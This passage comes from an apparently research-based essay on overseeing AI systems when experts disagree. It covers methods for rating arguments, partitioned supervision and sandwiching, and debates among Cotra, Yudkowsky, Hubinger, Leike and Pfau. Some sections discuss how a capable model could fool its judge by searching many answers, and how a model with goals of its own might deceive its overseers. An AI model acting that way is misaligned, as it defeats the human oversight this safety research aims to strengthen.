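| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much of the whole position a critique refutes. A critique that attacks a claim carrying half the weight of the position, and makes that claim half as believable, refutes a quarter of the position (0.5 × 0.5). Raters start from this product when choosing the overall score, then adjust it for qualities such as insight and clarity.

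The rules give no credit for appeals to authority. A critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets a strength of zero if its only point is that most philosophers reject dualism. So a model can't write a good critique just by reporting what most experts believe. It could still repeat a good objection from a textbook, and a model that rates critiques could learn to predict the raters' scores.

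One example concerns the widely held view that no set of facts about how things are can, by itself, show how they ought to be. The position claims to refute this view with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look like plain facts, but the conclusion is about what Bertie ought to do. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. You can accept that she believes it and still think that Bertie should stay single. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, gave it 0.9 and praised it for finding a hidden "ought".

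Another critique correctly attacks the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are true too, so anyone who accepts this premise already accepts that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't get from facts to an "ought", so a supervisor who checked only their conclusions would have rated them the same.

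Opus 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may well avoid this mistake. The example still illustrates how such ratings can catch a bad reason for a conclusion that may be right.

### How far the raters agreed

If people who disagree about conclusions also disagree about arguments, the method has no advantage. Cooper and colleagues tested this on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques and two more rated some, without seeing one another's scores. They discussed their disagreements in writing and in seven or eight hours of meetings, then revised their ratings. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, using a weighted average of the differences on the 0-to-1 scales.

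The raters' average distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, had a distance of 0.169. In nearly all cases where the raters had disagreed widely, their final overall scores were within 0.3 of each other. They even came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion, and the method depends on this kind of agreement.

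Much of the initial disagreement probably came from carelessness. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her ratings, which alone reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Other raters had misread a position or misjudged what share of a critique's claims were true. Such differences tend to disappear when people look again, so first ratings make arguments seem more contested than they are.

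Three large disagreements survived. One was over a critique of the position that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if his government removed his legs at birth, but not if he was born without them. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison. Another disagreement was over the critique that forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods violates people's right to choose where they live. Its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether the position had already taken this objection into account. Arguments in ethics often depend on intuitions like these, which also influence people's conclusions.

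The agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Each person's ratings are compared with an average that includes them, which makes the difference smaller. The raters were told not to change a score just because others disagreed, but they may still have influenced one another without noticing during eight hours of discussion. The group was also small, and most critiques have only Cooper's rating. She rated 946 of the 951, while the next most active rater scored 211. If she systematically overrates a certain kind of argument, a model that has learned to match her ratings will do the same and get a better score for it.

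The researchers acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A useful next step would be to give the same critiques to philosophers from rival traditions who have never met. Similar scores from a utilitarian and a Kantian would be much better evidence than agreement among colleagues.

Even perfect ratings would not reveal an objection nobody has thought of, or show how to combine the arguments into a verdict. A supervisor might know exactly how good each argument about Newcomb's problem is and still not know whether to take one box or two.

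### Specialists who only rule answers out

Sometimes experts can't say which answer is right but can say that a particular one is wrong. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is making a patient ill may be sure that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

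Each question has several options, and each option has its own specialist. For each question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask its specialist whether that option is correct. The specialist usually says no. The researchers then count how often the model chose an option that a specialist had ruled out.

Suppose a model answers 300 questions with four options each, specialists have ruled out one option on every question, and the model chose the ruled-out option on 30 of them, or 10%. The right answer is never ruled out, and the researchers pick at random among the three wrong options, so they catch only about a third of the model's errors. If they caught errors on 10% of the questions, the model was probably wrong on about 30% and right on 70%.

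If each question has K options and the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share q of the questions, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). Here K = 4 and q = 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

This estimate is right on average but less precise than one based on full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, researchers need (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the model's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, they need about 3.9 ruled-out options for each full answer. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, they need 71, so the method is much less attractive for hard questions with many possible answers.

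Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, including a set of medical exam questions. They estimated the model's score on that set at 90.6%, using enough ruled-out options to match the precision of full answers. Its score on the whole set was 92.7%. The researchers generated the specialists' replies from the answer key instead of asking real specialists, so the test shows that the statistics work if specialists make no mistakes. But in the 1970s, an infection specialist might wrongly have ruled out infection as the cause of stomach ulcers.

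The method also assumes that each question has exactly one right option. Suppose the question is which of four moral theories is correct, and the specialist for each option is a philosopher who defends that theory. Whichever philosopher the researchers pick will say that her own option is right. A model that always gives the same answer will match the chosen philosopher a quarter of the time, so its estimated accuracy will be 25%. If the four specialists were sceptics who each rejected their own option, the formula would also give 25% (3 × 0.75 − 2). In both cases, the result is the score for random guessing and does not depend on how good the model's answer is.

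Yin and colleagues accept that neither full answers nor ruled-out answers are reliable when the line between true and false is unclear. But experts who disagree about the best answer may still agree that some answers are terrible. Economists who argue about a small rise in the minimum wage would probably all reject a minimum of $1,000 an hour. A supervisor could use this agreement to catch a model's worst advice, even though she couldn't calculate the model's accuracy or choose between the remaining options.

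### Describing a divided field

When experts disagree, a supervisor can at least check whether the model describes their disagreement accurately. She needs a good survey of the field and a way to compare the model's description with it.

Suppose 60% of experts favour option A, 30% favour B and 10% are undecided, while the model's estimates are 85%, 10% and 5%. The differences are 25, 20 and 5 points. The total variation distance is half their sum, or 25 points, which means the model's estimates put a quarter of the experts in the wrong group. A model that presents a disputed view as the consensus will do badly on this test, which is useful because a supervisor who doesn't know the field might otherwise never learn about the dispute.

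Researchers can ask the model to state the shares, or they can ask it the question many times and count its answers. The two methods can give very different results. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the spread a model describes is closer to human opinion than the probabilities it gives to its own possible answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that was supposed to vary its answers to match a given spread gave one answer in over 94% of attempts for every spread tested.

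Models also tend to repeat themselves on questions that divide experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 12 models to make each clinical decision ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more where physicians disagreed. A patient who asked several times would get the same advice and might take this as a sign that doctors agree.

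When doctors disagree, it is better for the model to tell each patient so and explain why than to vary its answers to match the split among doctors. If 60% of doctors recommend surgery, a model that matched the split would tell six patients in ten only that they should have it, and the other four only that they should not. Researchers should therefore score the model's description of the dispute, including whether it gives a good version of each side's argument. Ratings like those of Cooper and colleagues could help them judge how well it presents the arguments.

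Comparing averages can hide disagreement among experts. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared models with physicists and philosophers of science on 30 statements and found average gaps of only 8.4% and 8.9%. But if half the experts completely agree with a statement and half completely disagree, a model that is always neutral will match their average exactly. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compared models with experts who were identifying people's values in interviews. Most models matched the experts' average judgements fairly well but were worse at showing where the experts disagreed.

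The survey matters as much as the model. Researchers can be wrong about what their own field believes, for example because a few prominent people do most of the talking. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers who work on language technology, partly to find such mistakes. A model trained on published arguments may reproduce the views of those who publish most. Who is surveyed also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk from AI, so a model could match either group and misrepresent the other.

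Above all, a perfect match doesn't show which side is right. A model that achieves one is still imitating experts, though it imitates a whole profession instead of one person. That is fine if the supervisor asked what experts think, but she may have wanted to know what is true.

### Ratings of moral advice

Another way to test a model on ethics is to compare its advice with an ethicist's. Suppose a newspaper sends its readers' dilemmas to both, and a thousand people rate the replies without knowing who wrote which. If they found the model's advice more thoughtful, trustworthy and moral, that would not by itself show that the model is better at ethics than the ethicist.

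But the ratings show only that people approved of its advice more. They may have recognised better reasoning, or they may have preferred advice that was kinder, more fluent or closer to what they already thought. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, later outcomes revealed bad advice that people had missed in their first ratings. But if a model advises someone to report his brother to the police, no later outcome will show whether that was right, and he may regret it even if it was.

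Researchers could learn more by asking people whether the man should report his brother, then showing them two equally well-written replies, one for reporting him and one against. If people mostly preferred the reply that agreed with them, the ratings would measure agreement rather than moral insight. If many gave high marks to a reply they disagreed with, they would be responding to something besides the verdict, though it might only be the style.

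Using ethicists as raters would probably help with judging the reasoning, since they know the common mistakes. It would not settle which verdict is right, because ethicists who support different theories may each prefer the advice that fits their own. A model trained on the public's ratings might learn to tell people that whatever they already wanted to do was right.

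## Whether success in settled fields carries over to contested questions

Checks that do not need an agreed answer cannot show that an answer to a contested question is right. A supervisor might therefore trust a method because it has worked elsewhere. If debate reliably helped laypeople judge claims about surgery and contract law, perhaps she could rely on it in moral philosophy too. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the method worked and whether the contested questions share the features that made it work.

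### Cotra's argument

Sandwiching stops working once a model is better than every human. In an appendix to her 2021 proposal, Cotra said she was unsure what researchers should do then, but she thought that a method with a good record would probably keep working. Her argument has three premises:

1. The non-experts succeeded without using the experts' knowledge, either directly or through their tools.
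2. Similar methods worked in several fields, and for supervisors at several levels of ability.
3. When a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, the only change is that it is a little further ahead of its supervisors.

She concluded that there would be no particular reason for the method to fail just above human level, and that researchers might do most of their work while experts can still check it.

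The argument from settled fields to contested questions is stronger than it may seem. Suppose that people who know no French, people with school French and people who are nearly fluent have all supervised a translation model well, and that experts only marked the results afterwards. If the experts all retired, the supervisors would do exactly what they did before, with a model that still knows more than they do. Their procedure doesn't depend on whether someone else could have translated the text better. It would be an odd coincidence if the method stopped working just when the model surpassed the best living translator.

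The conclusion covers only a small step beyond the best humans. A developer who repeats the step without being able to check the result takes on more risk each time. If each step has a 97% chance of being safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that all twenty of twenty steps are safe is only 54%.

Extending the argument to more capable models is a separate step from extending it to contested questions. A model could translate better than anyone alive while working only on sentences on which bilingual readers agree, and even a mediocre model can be asked about free will. Someone who wants to trust a superhuman system's advice on ethics has to extend the argument both to more capable models and to contested questions.

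### Whether the experts were really absent

Expert knowledge can get into an experiment in several ways. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study saw the correct answer after every question, and a model may have been trained on the experts' textbooks. Knowledge that comes in through the researchers is harder to notice.

Suppose a team tries twenty ways of helping non-experts, each on a different set of 100 questions, and the true accuracy with each is 70%. The best will score about 79% on average by luck alone. If the team reports only that one, it will seem to have found a nine-point improvement, which it found by using the answer key. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related point in comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He thought people who are hard to fool could check whether a method had protected people who are easy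 to fool, provided researchers did not try too many times.

New questions from the same field would expose the lucky winner, which would fall back to 70%, but not a method that the team had fitted to the field. For example, a team that works with reading-comprehension questions may learn to tell people to ask for quotations and check them. This advice helps when the story contains the answer, but much less when the question is whether a war would be just. A stricter test would be to develop a method in law and medicine, finalize every detail, and run it once in a field whose answer key the team has never seen. That field would still have to be settled, because otherwise nobody could mark the results.

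### What the tested fields have in common

Cotra's argument is about what we could conclude if a method succeeded widely. So far none has, and results have been mixed even on settled questions.

Testing supervision in more fields would help only if some of the test questions were ones on which experts disagree. Surgery, contract law and Lojban are very different subjects, but the questions that researchers take from them are all settled. Similarly, a drug company that has tested a drug on adults in ten countries still has little evidence about its effects on infants.

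Where experts agree, there is often a textbook, a test or a rule that anyone arguing for a wrong answer must contradict at some point, and an opponent can show the judge where. In a debate about Newcomb's problem, both sides can argue for hours without contradicting anything the judge could look up. If debate works because it exposes contradictions with sources the judge can check, its success on questions about surgery is little evidence that it will work on Newcomb's problem. That success is better evidence if debate works because people notice when a speaker avoids a question, since they can notice this on any subject.

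Researchers could partly test which explanation is right within settled fields by running the same debates with and without access to sources. They could also collect questions that once divided experts but were later settled by evidence, and group them by how divided the experts had been. If a method added ten points where all the experts had agreed, eight where four in five had, and six where three in five had, it would be reasonable to expect some benefit on questions that divide experts today. If the benefit disappeared at four in five, the method's record on settled questions would be nearly irrelevant to contested ones. However, almost all the questions collected would come from forecasting and science, because later evidence rarely settles ethical questions.

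Contested questions may also differ in kind from settled ones. In sandwiching, the non-experts succeed if they reach the judgement that experts would have reached. Even when no expert is available to check a translation, we know that success means a fluent reader would approve of it. Newcomb's problem has no such standard, because experts are split between two answers. A supervisor might know almost as much about free will as the model does and still be unable to check its answer, so the gap in knowledge isn't the main difficulty here.

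How much the lack of agreement matters depends on why the experts disagree. If economists disagree about next year's inflation, a supervisor can't aim for their shared judgement, but she can still try to get the AI to predict the actual rate. Cotra's argument therefore holds up fairly well in forecasting and in much of frontier science, but much less well in ethics and philosophy, where people dispute whether there are correct answers.

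A defender of the argument might argue that a good method improves people's reasoning, and that good reasoning is much the same in every field. This seems partly right, since a contradiction is a mistake in ethics as well as in surgery. But sandwiching experiments measure whether people reached the right conclusions, and those who did may have either reasoned well or trusted a model that was usually right. To support the defender's claim, researchers would need to show that the supervisors' reasoning had improved.

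### Other things that change with a stronger model

Yudkowsky's main worry was that other conditions would change along with the size of the gap. He listed some that might hold in an experiment and fail later. The model in the experiment may be too weak to understand human psychology in detail. The researchers may not have optimised very hard for outputs that people would approve of. The world may have stayed the same between training and use, whereas a very capable system could change it.

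The number of answers a system searches through can greatly affect whether it fools a judge. Suppose one bad answer in a thousand would fool her. If a system shows her a single bad answer, she will almost certainly reject it. But if it can predict her reactions well enough to consider ten thousand bad answers and show her the most convincing one, it will almost certainly fool her. An experiment with the first system would make her look very reliable. Yudkowsky saw some value in such experiments and supported more work of this general kind, but he objected to researchers who announce success without listing the conditions their method might need. He also thought it impossible for people to find in time one simple method that works at every level of capability, though he allowed that a textbook from the future might contain one.

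Evan Hubinger, who was also at MIRI, was more worried that researchers would learn too little from each task. To make a model give good medical advice, they might spend most of their time on details of medicine that are useless elsewhere. He compared this with research on the game of Go, which teaches a lot about AI if the methods are general and very little if they are specific to Go. Cotra agreed that the methods should be general and the tasks only case studies. If researchers follow that advice, success in one field is better evidence that the methods will work in another, because it depends less on the details of the first field.

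Hubinger also expected that a careful overseer could mostly avoid being accidentally fooled by the training process, which has no plan, but not by a model that is trying to deceive her. In a later essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he discusses how such a model might arise if enough training on the outcomes of long tasks that involve influencing the world selects for systems with goals of their own. Two years earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20–25%. If he is right about the mechanism, a method could pass every test on models that answer exam questions and fail on one trained to run a company, even if the two models know the same amount.

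### Leike's optimism and Pfau's reply

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, increasingly looks solvable. During 2025, Anthropic tested its models by having one AI agent try to get a model to misbehave while another AI judged the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, the models from September and November behaved much better than those from May. Fairly simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

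He also says that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of 2025. The team didn't know why, but its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks it had labels for, so methods that add reasoning can't improve the answers.

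If the guess is right, part of the reason may be how people collect labels. Labels are easiest to get for questions that experts quickly answer the same way, and a long argument adds little to those. Questions that need a long argument are more likely to divide experts, so fewer of them have reliable labels. The team's disappointing result may therefore be weak evidence about contested questions, as a good result would have been.

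Leike thinks people may not need to solve this problem themselves if they can build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could still understand its work, and it could work out how to align more capable systems. He points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by the share of the performance gap that a student model recovers in weak-to-strong training. If the AI couldn't judge well which ideas were promising, it could try many and repeat the most interesting experiments. This may well work where results are easy to recognise. But researchers need the correct answers to calculate the recovered gap, so they can't use this measure for contested questions.

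Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied to Leike with three objections. First, human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but if copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. Second, reviewers cannot easily isolate the difficult judgements, because even someone writing routine code decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Third, Pfau expects good judgement to become less likely to carry over from checkable work. Today, mathematicians explain their proofs to one another in ordinary language, so a model can learn from many examples how a good explanation relates to a valid proof. There will be no such examples for proofs beyond human ability, and people's preferences will have more influence on what the model learns.

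Leike accepted the concern about shared mistakes, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to be able to correct for those mistakes. He thought most of the small judgements don't matter much. He also said that an AI doing research at human level doesn't need to go far beyond human examples, which developers can collect from alignment researchers. Still, he named performance on fuzzy tasks as one of the plan's biggest weak points.

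Leike's answer is convincing for mistakes that a reviewer would notice once she looked, but Pfau was mainly worried about mistakes she would still miss. Human examples are also less useful on contested questions than Leike's reply suggests. A developer can collect a hundred researchers' judgements about which project to fund, but if the researchers disagree, the developer still has to decide whose judgement the model should learn.

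### Training on one task to improve another

Developers could try to avoid judging contested answers by training a model on a related task that they can mark and hoping that the skill carries over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Pfau co-wrote, calls the related task a training proxy and the contested one the true task. In its example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two look similar, and a model that learned to predict the results might also learn what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

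It is hard to check whether success in settled fields carries over to contested questions. Suppose a central bank wants advice on policy for the next thirty years, and its developers train a model on monthly inflation forecasts until its errors fall by half. The model's long-term advice may have improved a great deal, stayed the same, or become worse because the model now relies on signals that matter only for a month. To find out, the developers would need a way to grade the thirty-year advice, and if they had one, they could have trained the model on that advice directly.

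The paper suggests two ways to address this problem. One is to develop a theory of how training on one task affects performance on others, good enough to predict the result without measuring it. Researchers would have to test the theory on tasks they can mark, but if it correctly predicted where training does and doesn't carry over, it would be much better support than a list of successes.

Alternatively, researchers could use scalable oversight to judge the true task better, but then they need to know that the oversight method works on that task. The paper proposes to test such methods by sandwiching and on completed research. If researchers relied only on sandwiching, their trust in the proxy would depend on the oversight method, and their trust in the method would depend on settled questions. They would need Cotra's argument, or something like it, to extend that trust to contested questions.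 Completed research is more helpful because its results sometimes answer questions on which experts disagreed.

### Whether checkable training improves other work

Some people expect that training models on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will improve them at everything else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in connection with this view but expresses doubt about it. Models already write well, but that may not be a result of training on checkable tasks, because people can judge writing reliably and developers can train on those judgements directly.

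The benefits of training clearly carry over from some checkable tasks to others. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 coding tasks improved a model's results on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. There is some evidence of wider effects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, did much better on other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often lost other skills. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 is very good at creative writing, although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. However, one model isn't enough to tell which part of its training made it a good writer.

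Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies got a reward when their final answer was correct, while others got a score from a reward model that never saw the correct answer. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model in two tests of open-ended conversation.

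| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, scored by reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, scored by reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, which is evidence that some of what a model learns carries over. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer users properly, which the untrained model could not yet do. But the gain levelled off far below what training on conversation achieved, and a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better (30.3% on AlpacaEval). Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

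The conversation scores are hard to interpret for contested questions. The reward model was trained on human preferences, and the judge decides which reply is preferable, so the training and the test reward similar things. A reply about the minimum wage could win because it is clear and helpful, whether or not its advice is sound.

Cooper and colleagues' ratings of philosophical critiques are a closer test of the skill that matters. The researchers compared models with and without "thinking", the long step-by-step reasoning that developers train mostly on mathematics and programming. The error in the table is the share of critique pairs that a model ranked in the wrong order, weighted by how far apart the main human rater scored them. Random scores would give an error of 0.173. The figures after ± give the 95% confidence intervals.

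| Model, or pair of related models | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.086 ± 0.018 | 0.090 ± 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.094 ± 0.018 | 0.099 ± 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.112 ± 0.021 | 0.098 ± 0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.111 ± 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 ± 0.018 | 0.112 ± 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.135 ± 0.021 | 0.146 ± 0.022 |
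| Qwen3-30B | 0.138 ± 0.020 | 0.139 ± 0.022 |
| Magistral and Mistral Medium | 0.141 ± 0.022 | 0.145 ± 0.022 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.149 ± 0.021 | 0.142 ± 0.017 |
| Magistral and Mistral Small | 0.150 ± 0.020 | 0.165 ± 0.024 |

Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average reduction was negligible, about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues believe longer reasoning can help with this task, and their best guess is that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to it.

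That guess goes somewhat beyond the data. Even without thinking, a model could write out its analysis before giving its scores, as Claude Opus 4 did for the critique about Aunt Dahlia. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of reasoning, not reasoning with no reasoning. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have trained thinking on a wider range of subjects.

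In the same dataset, however, newer and larger models generally did better. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 had an error of 0.152, while GPT-5 had 0.080. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because training a model to please its users could make its judgement worse. Some of the general progress in AI did carry over to judging philosophical arguments, even though thinking alone made little difference. The improvement may reflect better judgement or a better sense of how a careful philosopher would rate an argument.

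Training on questions with a single right answer might make models worse at recognising disputes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people had split on questions such as whether a post was hate speech. They compared reasoning models, which developers train on checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. The reasoning models' predictions were closer to the real split in 18% of comparisons on posts and chatbot replies that had strongly divided people, but in 62% on a random sample, where people mostly agreed.

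Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions. The comparison is imperfect, since most of the reasoning models had learned by imitating a larger model instead of going through the training themselves. The people who labelled the data were also not experts settling difficult questions. But if the result holds for experts, the training that makes a model better at settled questions could also make it less likely to warn a supervisor when a question is contested.
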